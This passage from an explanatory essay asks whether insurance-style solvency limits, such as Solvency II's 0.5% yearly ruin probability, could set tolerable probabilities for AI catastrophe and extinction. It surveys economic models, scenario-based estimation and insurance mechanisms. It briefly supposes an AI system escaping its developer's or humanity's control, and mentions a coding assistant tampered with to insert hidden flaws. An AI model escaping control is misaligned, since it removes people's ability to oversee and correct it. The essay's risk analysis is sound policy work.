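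Asking the public might be more legitimate. America's nuclear regulators consulted the public on their safety goals, and Ziosi and colleagues cite proposals for panels that would give the public and other groups a say in AI limits. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to set the thresholds, which is close to how the EU settled on 0.5% for insurers.

### The case against a number

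The main objection to a numerical limit is that nobody can reliably tell whether a company meets it. There have been few incidents to learn from, and experts don't understand well why AI systems fail. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might want to misuse them. Even an insurer with ten years of results can badly misestimate its one-in-200 loss, and AI developers have much less evidence.

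A limit also gives companies a reason to produce estimates that fall below it. To make this harder, Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask a different expert about each stage of an attack, which would make the total harder to manipulate. For a biological weapon, the stages might be having the idea, getting the materials, producing more of them, preparing the weapon and releasing it. But errors in the same direction multiply. If each of the five experts put their stage 20% too low, the combined probability would be about a third of the true one.

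Some critics object that general-purpose AI is like electricity, and that no developer can foresee or be responsible for everything people do with it. This is a good reason to limit what a threshold covers. Koessler and colleagues suggest focusing on single events that cause large-scale harm and in which the misused product was not built by another company.

Choosing the number also means deciding how much to value a human life or future generations, and people will disagree. But companies that release models already make these choices, and without a stated limit nobody else can see what they chose. A fixed limit on risk may also seem too rigid for such a new technology, but it is less rigid than a fixed list of controls, because the limit can stay the same while the controls change. Anthropic stopped listing the exact controls that future models would need because it found such lists too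 rigid.

These arguments are strong against letting a number alone decide whether a model is released, but weaker against stating a number at all. The Bank of England could only very broadly estimate how much the UK government's reform raised the risk of insurers failing, but MPs could still see from the estimate that ministers were accepting more risk than the regulator wanted.

Koessler and colleagues propose a use for the number that doesn't require much precision. When an estimate exceeds the limit, the company would have to tell its board or a regulator, or run more thorough tests, possibly with outside experts. Similarly, insurers that fall below their SCR can stay open while they recover.

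## What would an insurance-style limit on AI catastrophe require?

Koessler and colleagues drew on other industries' risk limits for their advice on AI, but insurance solvency rules are not among their main examples, and few if any other writers seem to have compared those rules with AI limits. Insurance is a useful case because European legislators turned a yearly probability of failure into duties that thousands of companies carry out. They had to define the event, choose a period and a probability, and decide who estimates the risk, who checks the estimate, and what happens when a company nears the limit.

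| Step | Solvency II | What AI governance has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Assets worth less than obligations | Several definitions of severe harm, some starting at 50 deaths | One definition for every developer |
| Period | One year | Tests before release and regular reports | A stated period in which harm counts |
| Accepted probability | 0.5% | Words such as "acceptable" | A number |
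| Who estimates | The insurer, with a standard formula or an approved model | The developer, sometimes with outside testers | A common method |
| Who checks | The national supervisor | Some duties to send frameworks to an authority | Official approval of the risk estimate |
| Near the limit | A recovery plan, then loss of authorisation | Developers' promises to add safeguards or delay | Deadlines tied to the estimate |

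### The event, the period and the missing buffer

An insurer is insolvent when its assets fall below its obligations, whether a hurricane or a dishonest manager caused the shortfall, so legislators never had to list the causes. A limit on AI could also be defined by an outcome, such as any event in which an AI model causes more than a million deaths. The hard part is deciding when a model has caused the deaths. Koessler and colleagues start with the legal test of whether the harm would have happened without the model. That test alone would include a huge number of marginal contributions, so they suggest counting only direct effects. Deaths from a weapon that criminals built with a model's help would count, but harm to workers who lost their jobs to AI would not.

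The limit also needs to specify the area it covers. American nuclear regulators count people within one mile of a plant when they limit the risk to individuals, and people within 50 miles when they limit the risk to society. An AI limit would probably have to cover the whole world, since a model's users can be anywhere.

Everyday talk about AI risk is much less precise than this. Researchers often give their "p(doom)", a guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Two people who both say 10% may therefore be talking about different events.

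A one-year period suits insurers because the supervisor can step in before the next year starts. It suits AI less well because a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can't recall them, and someone may use them years later. A better rule might limit the harm from decisions made in a given year, whenever that harm happens. American capital rules already treat insurers' old claims in a similar way.

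Solvency II also relies on own funds, the capital an insurer holds to absorb losses, and AI has no equivalent. A supervisor can tell an insurer that is €5 million short to raise €5 million. An AI developer can add safeguards, restrict who uses a model or delay its release, but nobody can say with any confidence how much each of these reduces the probability of a catastrophe. A supervisor could therefore tell a developer that it was over the limit, but not what would bring it back under. This is a good reason to keep capability thresholds alongside a probability limit, since a developer can at least test whether a model has crossed a threshold.

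### Can the 0.5% be carried over?

If an event that would kill all 8 billion people has a 0.5% chance of happening in a given year, the expected number of deaths is

$$0.005 \times 8{,}000{,}000{,}000 = 40{,}000{,}000$$

or 40 million a year. About 60 million people now die each year from all causes. The motor insurer in the earlier example, which also had a 0.5% chance of ruin, left an average of about €33,000 a year in claims unpaid.

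Regulators accept a 0.5% probability of insolvency for insurers because several conditions limit the damage. The table applies each condition to a catastrophe with millions of deaths and to human extinction.

| What makes an insurer's failure bearable | Millions of deaths | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| The loss has an upper bound | No bound that a contract can set | Everyone alive, and all later generations |
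| Someone compensates the victims | Only the survivors, and only in part | Nobody is left to pay or be paid |
| Another company takes over the policies | Other institutions could restore some services | No |
| The company can close slowly | Only if the harm builds up slowly | No |
| Competitors survive and carry the cost | Probably, though badly damaged | No |

Compensation fails in catastrophes far smaller than human extinction. American economists often value preventing one death at around $10 million, and *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) uses the same figure. At that value, a million deaths are a loss of $10 trillion, more than the roughly $8 trillion that the world's insurers collect in premiums each year (Trust, Saye and colleagues, 2025, *Planetary Solvency*). A policyholder who eventually receives the full claim has lost only time, but paying relatives does not compensate the people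 who died.

How quickly a developer can stop a harm depends on the kind of harm. Within hours, it can shut off access to a model that runs on its own computers, much faster than any insurer can wind up. But shutting off access won't stop a virus that someone has already made with the model's help.

Insurance supervisors also learn from failures, as EIOPA did from its database of troubled insurers. Regulators would learn a lot from an AI catastrophe that killed millions, but only after those deaths, and no one would be left to learn from extinction.

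So the 0.5% limit doesn't carry over to either kind of catastrophe. It might carry over to the smallest events that developers call severe, such as a cyberattack that costs $1 billion and kills nobody. Money can repair most of that damage, and other companies can take over the work. Munari and colleagues propose setting insurers a separate limit for each size of loss, with stricter limits for larger losses. That proposal is more useful here than the 0.5% limit. A regulator could accept a 0.5% yearly chance of a $1 billion loss and set far lower limits for a million deaths and for extinction.

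### One limit for each developer, or one for the world?

Solvency II gives every insurer the same limit, and it doesn't matter much to a policyholder of one insurer how many others there are. With extinction it matters a great deal, because everybody is exposed to every developer. If five developers each have a 0.5% chance of causing it, and the chances are independent, the total is

$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^5 \approx 2.5\%$$

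The table gives the total for other numbers of developers, and the limit each would need to keep the total at 0.5%.

| Developers, each at 0.5% a year | Total chance in a year | Total chance over ten years | Limit for each if the yearly total is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 22% | 0.10% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 39% | 0.05% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 63% | 0.025% |

Independence between failures makes insurance safer, because other companies are left to absorb the cost, but it increases the total risk of extinction from AI. If the five developers' models were all dangerous in exactly the same circumstances, the total risk would be 0.5%, because extinction can happen only once. If those circumstances never overlapped, it would be 2.5%. The true figure is presumably in between, since developers use similar methods but have different safeguards and customers.

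A regulator would therefore have to set a limit for the world and divide it among developers. Every new developer would shrink the others' shares, so existing developers would have a strong reason to lobby against newcomers. The division also works only if everyone takes part. If five developers each keep to 0.1% and one outside the system runs a 2% risk, the total is about 2.5%, the same as for five developers at 0.5% each.

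### The case for a far lower limit

*Upper bounds on tolerable risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects safety standards from engineering and medicine. American bridge designers aim for a failure probability of about one in 4,300 over a typical 75-year life, or about one in 320,000 a year. The 0.5% yearly limit for insurers is 1,600 times higher. American limits on air pollutants allow a lifetime cancer risk of one in 10,000 for people living within 50 kilometres of a plant and one in a million for the general public. The post also describes the Citicorp Center, a New York skyscraper whose one-in-16 yearly chance of collapse people found intolerable. Five independent developers, each with a 0.5% yearly chance of causing extinction, would together reach a one-in-16 chance in under three years.

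According to the post, a gamble with everyone's life and no second chance calls for a much lower tolerance for failure than a building does. In its account, standards like these are set so that failures almost never happen, and the failures that do occur probably involve someone who ignored the standard. That resembles the European insurers that were ruined by their managers rather than by the risks they had modelled.

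Before the first atomic test in 1945, scientists considered whether the bomb might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. The physicist Arthur Compton said in 1959 that he had approved the test after calculating the odds at slightly less than one in three million, according to *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*. Max Tegmark and three of his students at MIT want AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. One in three million is 15,000 times stricter than 0.5%, but with today's population it still amounts to about 2,700 expected deaths from a single decision.

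One way to decide how far the limit should be below the other standards is to lower it in proportion to the number of deaths. The laxest limit that Koessler and colleagues found for an accident killing 1,000 people was one in a million a year. Extinction would kill eight million times as many, so the matching limit is about one in eight trillion. No developer could demonstrate that it met this limit, so in practice the rule would ban whatever it applied to. Some supporters of a very low limit would be content with that. The post argues that regulators shouldn't ask for "fake low probabilities", and that abundant caution is more important than a perfectly calibrated estimate.

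### Weighing the risk against the benefits

Jones, an economist at Stanford, instead asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. In his simple model, using AI makes consumption grow at a rate $g$ but has a yearly probability $\delta$ of killing everyone. Society should keep using it as long as

$$\delta \times v(c) \le g$$

where $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, for someone who consumes $c$. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000, so $v$ is about 6. A 1% chance of extinction therefore costs each person about 6% of a year's consumption. If AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, which is five times the American average of the past 150 years, the gamble pays.

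Accepting a risk of death in exchange for higher consumption stops being worthwhile as people get richer, because another year of life becomes more valuable and extra consumption becomes less so. How quickly this happens depends on $\gamma$, a measure of risk aversion. When $\gamma$ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing. When it is 2 or 3, wellbeing has an upper limit, however much people consume. Economists mostly use values of 1 or more.

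The next table gives the total risk society should run before it stops using AI. The 0.5% column is calculated with Jones's formulas but isn't in his paper.

| Risk aversion ($\gamma$) | Extinction risk of 0.5% a year | 1% a year | 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50%, over 140 years | 33%, over 40 years | None |
| 2 | 5%, over 11 years | 4%, over 4.5 years | None |
| 3 | 3%, over 5.7 years | 2%, over 2.4 years | None |

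At $\gamma = 1$ and a 1% yearly risk, society should continue until consumption has risen 55-fold, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. At $\gamma = 2$, it should stop once consumption has risen by 57%. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should not start at any level of risk aversion, because 2% of 6 is 12%, which exceeds the 10% growth rate.

The break-even yearly risk is $g/6$, or about 1.7% when growth is 10%. At that growth rate, one developer with a yearly risk of 0.5% is below the break-even risk, but five independent developers at 0.5% each together exceed it. If AI delivered 3% growth a year, the break-even risk would be 0.5%, which happens to match the figure for insurers. Jones calls his values for $\delta$ "completely made up", so his results are best read as showing how the answer depends on the assumptions.

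His richer model replaces the yearly risk with a one-off risk when society adopts AI. It also lets AI halve the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, which would double life expectancy to 200 years. The table gives the highest one-off chance of extinction worth accepting.

| Risk aversion ($\gamma$) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
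|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

For people with a $\gamma$ of 2 or 3, unlimited wealth hardly changes the cutoff, but longer lives change it greatly because extra years of life are the same kind of thing as the lives at risk. When Jones gives more weight to the distant future, with $\gamma$ at 2 and infinite consumption, the cutoff falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives, since more future is at stake. If AI halves the death rate, the cutoff rises to 91%, because later generations live longer too.

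These cutoffs are many times higher than the limits engineers use, and there are good reasons not to adopt them as limits. They are break-even points, so a society that accepted a 4.9% risk would expect to be no better off than without AI.

The cutoffs also assume a choice between adopting AI now and never adopting it. Jones mentions that delay may be better while the risk can still fall, and his formulas show that a short delay loses little. Take $\gamma = 2$, 10% growth and a 4% one-off risk. Waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk to about 3.9%. If AI would also halve the death rate, waiting loses more, and the risk must fall to about 3.4%. On these assumptions, a year of safety research that removed a sixth of the danger would justify a year's pause, even though 4% is far below the 29% cutoff. *The AI Dilemma*, a forum post that extends Jones's model, at first miscalculated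 optimal pauses. In its author's corrected code, some pauses are optimal.

Rich and poor people would also disagree about the limit, even if they agreed about everything else, because the poor have more to gain from growth. At $\gamma = 2$ and 10% growth, someone with half the average American consumption should accept a yearly risk of up to 4%, and someone with twice the average only 0.8%. A single limit for the world would impose one group's preference on the other, and the companies making the decision are run by very rich people.

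Finally, Jones's calculation treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse. On that view, his cutoffs are upper bounds on the tolerable risk, and only if the benefits are as large as he assumes.

### Can anyone estimate the probability?

Whichever limit a regulator chose, someone would have to judge whether a developer met it. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts, reported by Lawfare, the median respondent put the probability of an extinction-level event at 5%, and a tenth put it at 25% or more. Spread evenly over ten years, 5% is about 0.5% a year. So if the median expert is right and the danger falls mainly in the next decade, the annual risk of extinction from AI is already about as high as the risk of insolvency that the law allows an insurer, and it exceeds every stricter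 limit.

Individual estimates differ far more than that. Axios reports that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts his p(doom) at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, regards any figure as a wild guess and thinks doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. A regulator can't just average such views. Even if everyone else said zero, giving Yampolskiy's figure a weight of 1% would produce an average of about 1%, twice the insurers' limit, so the rule for combining opinions would settle the outcome before anyone examined a particular model.

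Gen Re, a reinsurer, compares estimating risk to drawing from two urns. One holds 19 blue marbles and one amber marble, so the chance of drawing amber is known to be one in 20. The other is frosted glass, and its mix of colours is unknown. Gen Re puts much of the extreme risk from AI in the frosted urn, because the largest events have never happened at scale. A computer model will still produce a probability for them, but that number comes from the model's assumptions.

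Insurers can protect themselves without knowing how likely a catastrophe is. Gen Re gives the example of an insurer that collects $150 million a year from 10,000 cyber policies, each with a limit of $2 million. Ordinary incidents cost a predictable $50 million. Then attackers tamper with an AI coding assistant that 4,000 of the customers use, so that it writes hidden weaknesses into their software. Nobody can say how likely this is, but the most the insurer could owe is 4,000 times $2 million, or $8 billion. If each contract caps losses from a shared software supplier at $100,000, the maximum falls to $400 million.

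The contract protects the insurer but doesn't reduce the harm, because the customers bear the other $7.6 billion. A regulator could apply the same idea to the harm itself. If only 50 vetted laboratories may use a model that can help design viruses, fewer people could misuse it, however likely each of them is to do so. This works less well for a system that might escape its developer's control, since it might spread beyond those laboratories.

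*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes a deeper difficulty, which is that assigning probabilities requires a list of possible outcomes, and nobody can write that list for frontier AI. Drug regulators may not know how often a new medicine will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is. Frezal made a related point about insurers, that ordinary years reveal little about crises with different causes. Insurers do at least know that a crisis would involve losing money.

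Trust and colleagues, writing about climate risk, still think that "a best estimate is better than no estimate at all". Leaving out a risk because it is uncertain amounts to treating it as zero.

### Scenario writers and underwriters

Carpenter and colleagues propose a procedure borrowed from terrorism insurance. The American government programme that shares insurers' losses from terrorism asks them to report what they would have to pay after hypothetical attacks. One request describes a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, with 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, on a Tuesday at 11 in the morning with a light wind from the south-west.

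For AI, one group would write scenarios in this much detail and a separate group of experienced underwriters (people who price risks for insurers) would estimate their probability and cost. The steps are as follows:

1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit or a government body, writes a scenario.
2. The underwriters estimate its probability over a given period and the losses if it happens.
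3. Meanwhile they watch for real events and adjust their estimates.
4. The agency combines the results into an updated estimate of the risk.
5. It publishes the scenario and the estimate.
6. It writes another scenario and starts again.

In one example, a terrorist asks an AI system for poisons that are cheap to make from easily available ingredients, and makes five vials in a borrowed laboratory. One winter morning he leaves traces of poison in 20 New York subway cars on five lines. His gloves and mask attract no attention, and 5,000 people ride in those cars before the subway closes.

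The mathematics behind this is close to Lundberg and Cramér's model of an insurer. Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has imagined yet. Each round of the exercise moves some from the unimagined group to the imagined one. Carpenter and colleagues want the writers to be independent of the underwriters. They expect the exercise to calm some fears as well as raise others, because a vague danger can look less likely once someone has to spell out every step.

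This is the closest existing proposal to an insurer's own calculation, and it would supply much of what the table of six steps lacks under "who estimates". But the terrorism programme mainly requires estimates of the size of the loss, so it is a better precedent for estimating severity than probability. The total probability is also a lower bound, because it leaves out scenarios the agency hasn't thought of. If the agency has ten scenarios that don't overlap, each with a one-in-10,000 yearly chance, the total is 0.1%. If it thinks of ten more like them next year, the total doubles even though the actual risk hasn't changed. A developer that wrote its own scenarios could lower its total by listing fewer, which is a good reason to give the job to somebody else.

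### Insurers and investors as a check

When a company must buy insurance, its insurer also monitors it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when this makes the company safer. Insurance reduces the company's incentive to be careful because someone else pays for the losses, a problem known as moral hazard. An insurer can offset this by inspecting the company, charging more for bad practice, refusing cover or paying for safety research. Harm falls only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

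Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, thinks insurers could do so for frontier AI, because developers are racing for market share and can't pay for the worst disasters anyway. The insurer also gains from research that no single developer would fund. LawAI compares such an insurer to one that covers a whole neighbourhood and benefits from a safety measure that protects all the houses. But Trout doesn't expect this to happen by itself, so he recommends a law requiring the few largest developers to insure against catastrophes only, preferably through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. He would rule out an insurer that is owned by one developer and covers only that developer.

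Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), proposes rules for AI developers based on those for nuclear power. Developers would be liable regardless of fault, up to a limit, and would have to carry insurance. The rules would cover events that cause catastrophic losses and events that "easily could have caused" them. Including near misses would help regulators learn about catastrophes before one happens.

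A mutual would itself have to be solvent, and the 0.5% rule would not ensure that. If it covered only an AI catastrophe with a 0.4% yearly probability, the rule would require no capital, as with the rare policy in the earlier example. The mutual's supervisor would instead have to require enough capital to cover a specified disaster.

Catastrophe bonds avoid this problem because investors put up the money in advance. Insurers already use them for hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a version for AI. Investors pay into a separate company, which holds the money in safe assets, and the developer pays them a yearly coupon. If a defined disaster happens, the money pays for the damage and the investors lose some or all of it. The trigger could be a court ruling, a measurable event (such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount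 of resources) or total losses across the industry.

The coupon would be the expected yearly loss plus a multiple of it. With an assumed loss of 2% and a multiple of 4 to 6, the coupon would be 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could raise $350 million to $500 million. Each developer's coupon would include a surcharge based on independent safety audits, so careful companies would pay less.

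The amounts are tiny compared with the harm. At $10 million a life, $500 million corresponds to 50 deaths. The incentive is also small. According to the proposal, the leading developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on safety research and compliance, so they could easily ignore a surcharge that doubled a $10 million payment.

AI Frontiers also suggests that weak demand for the bonds might mean the risk is higher than developers assume. The price would be a rough guide to that risk at best. A 12% coupon implies an expected loss of 4% if investors want an extra return of 2 times the expected loss, and 1.7% if they want 6 times. A market could price moderate disasters fairly well, but the price would leave out extinction almost entirely, since investors have no reason to care about losing money if nobody is alive to spend it.

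### What actuaries propose for the planet

The actuaries' professional body and the University of Exeter have already tried to apply solvency to a risk that everyone shares. *Planetary Solvency*, by Trust and colleagues, treats the climate and nature as the assets that support human society, and defines "risk of ruin" as the loss of prosperity through severe social and economic disruption. It argues that governments have accepted much more risk than they realise, citing commonly used carbon budgets (the amount of carbon dioxide the world can still emit) that give only an even chance of keeping warming well below 2°C. Missing that target isn't the same as ruin, but no insurance supervisor would accept a plan with an even chance of failure.

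They recommend limits on risk, and an independent body that would assess the position every year and could report to the UN Security Council. Governments could not veto its reports. They would also use reverse stress testing, because it makes people consider possibilities they would rather not discuss. An AI version could use all of these measures. The limits would have to rest partly on physical or technical signs, such as climate tipping points and AI capability thresholds, because nobody can measure the probability of catastrophe directly.

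According to Resilience, the actuaries judged that the world is already outside its risk tolerance. Their January 2026 follow-up, the IFoA's *Parasol Lost*, calls for a recovery plan. An insurer that breaches its SCR has two months to submit such a plan, but governments face no deadline for a planetary plan and don't have to accept the actuaries' limit.

Frontier AI may be easier to supervise than carbon emissions in one respect, because billions of people and companies emit carbon dioxide but only a handful of developers build the most capable models. A supervisor could give each developer a share of the limit and a deadline. But the supervisor's authority would end at the border, and a developer in another country could use up the whole limit by itself.
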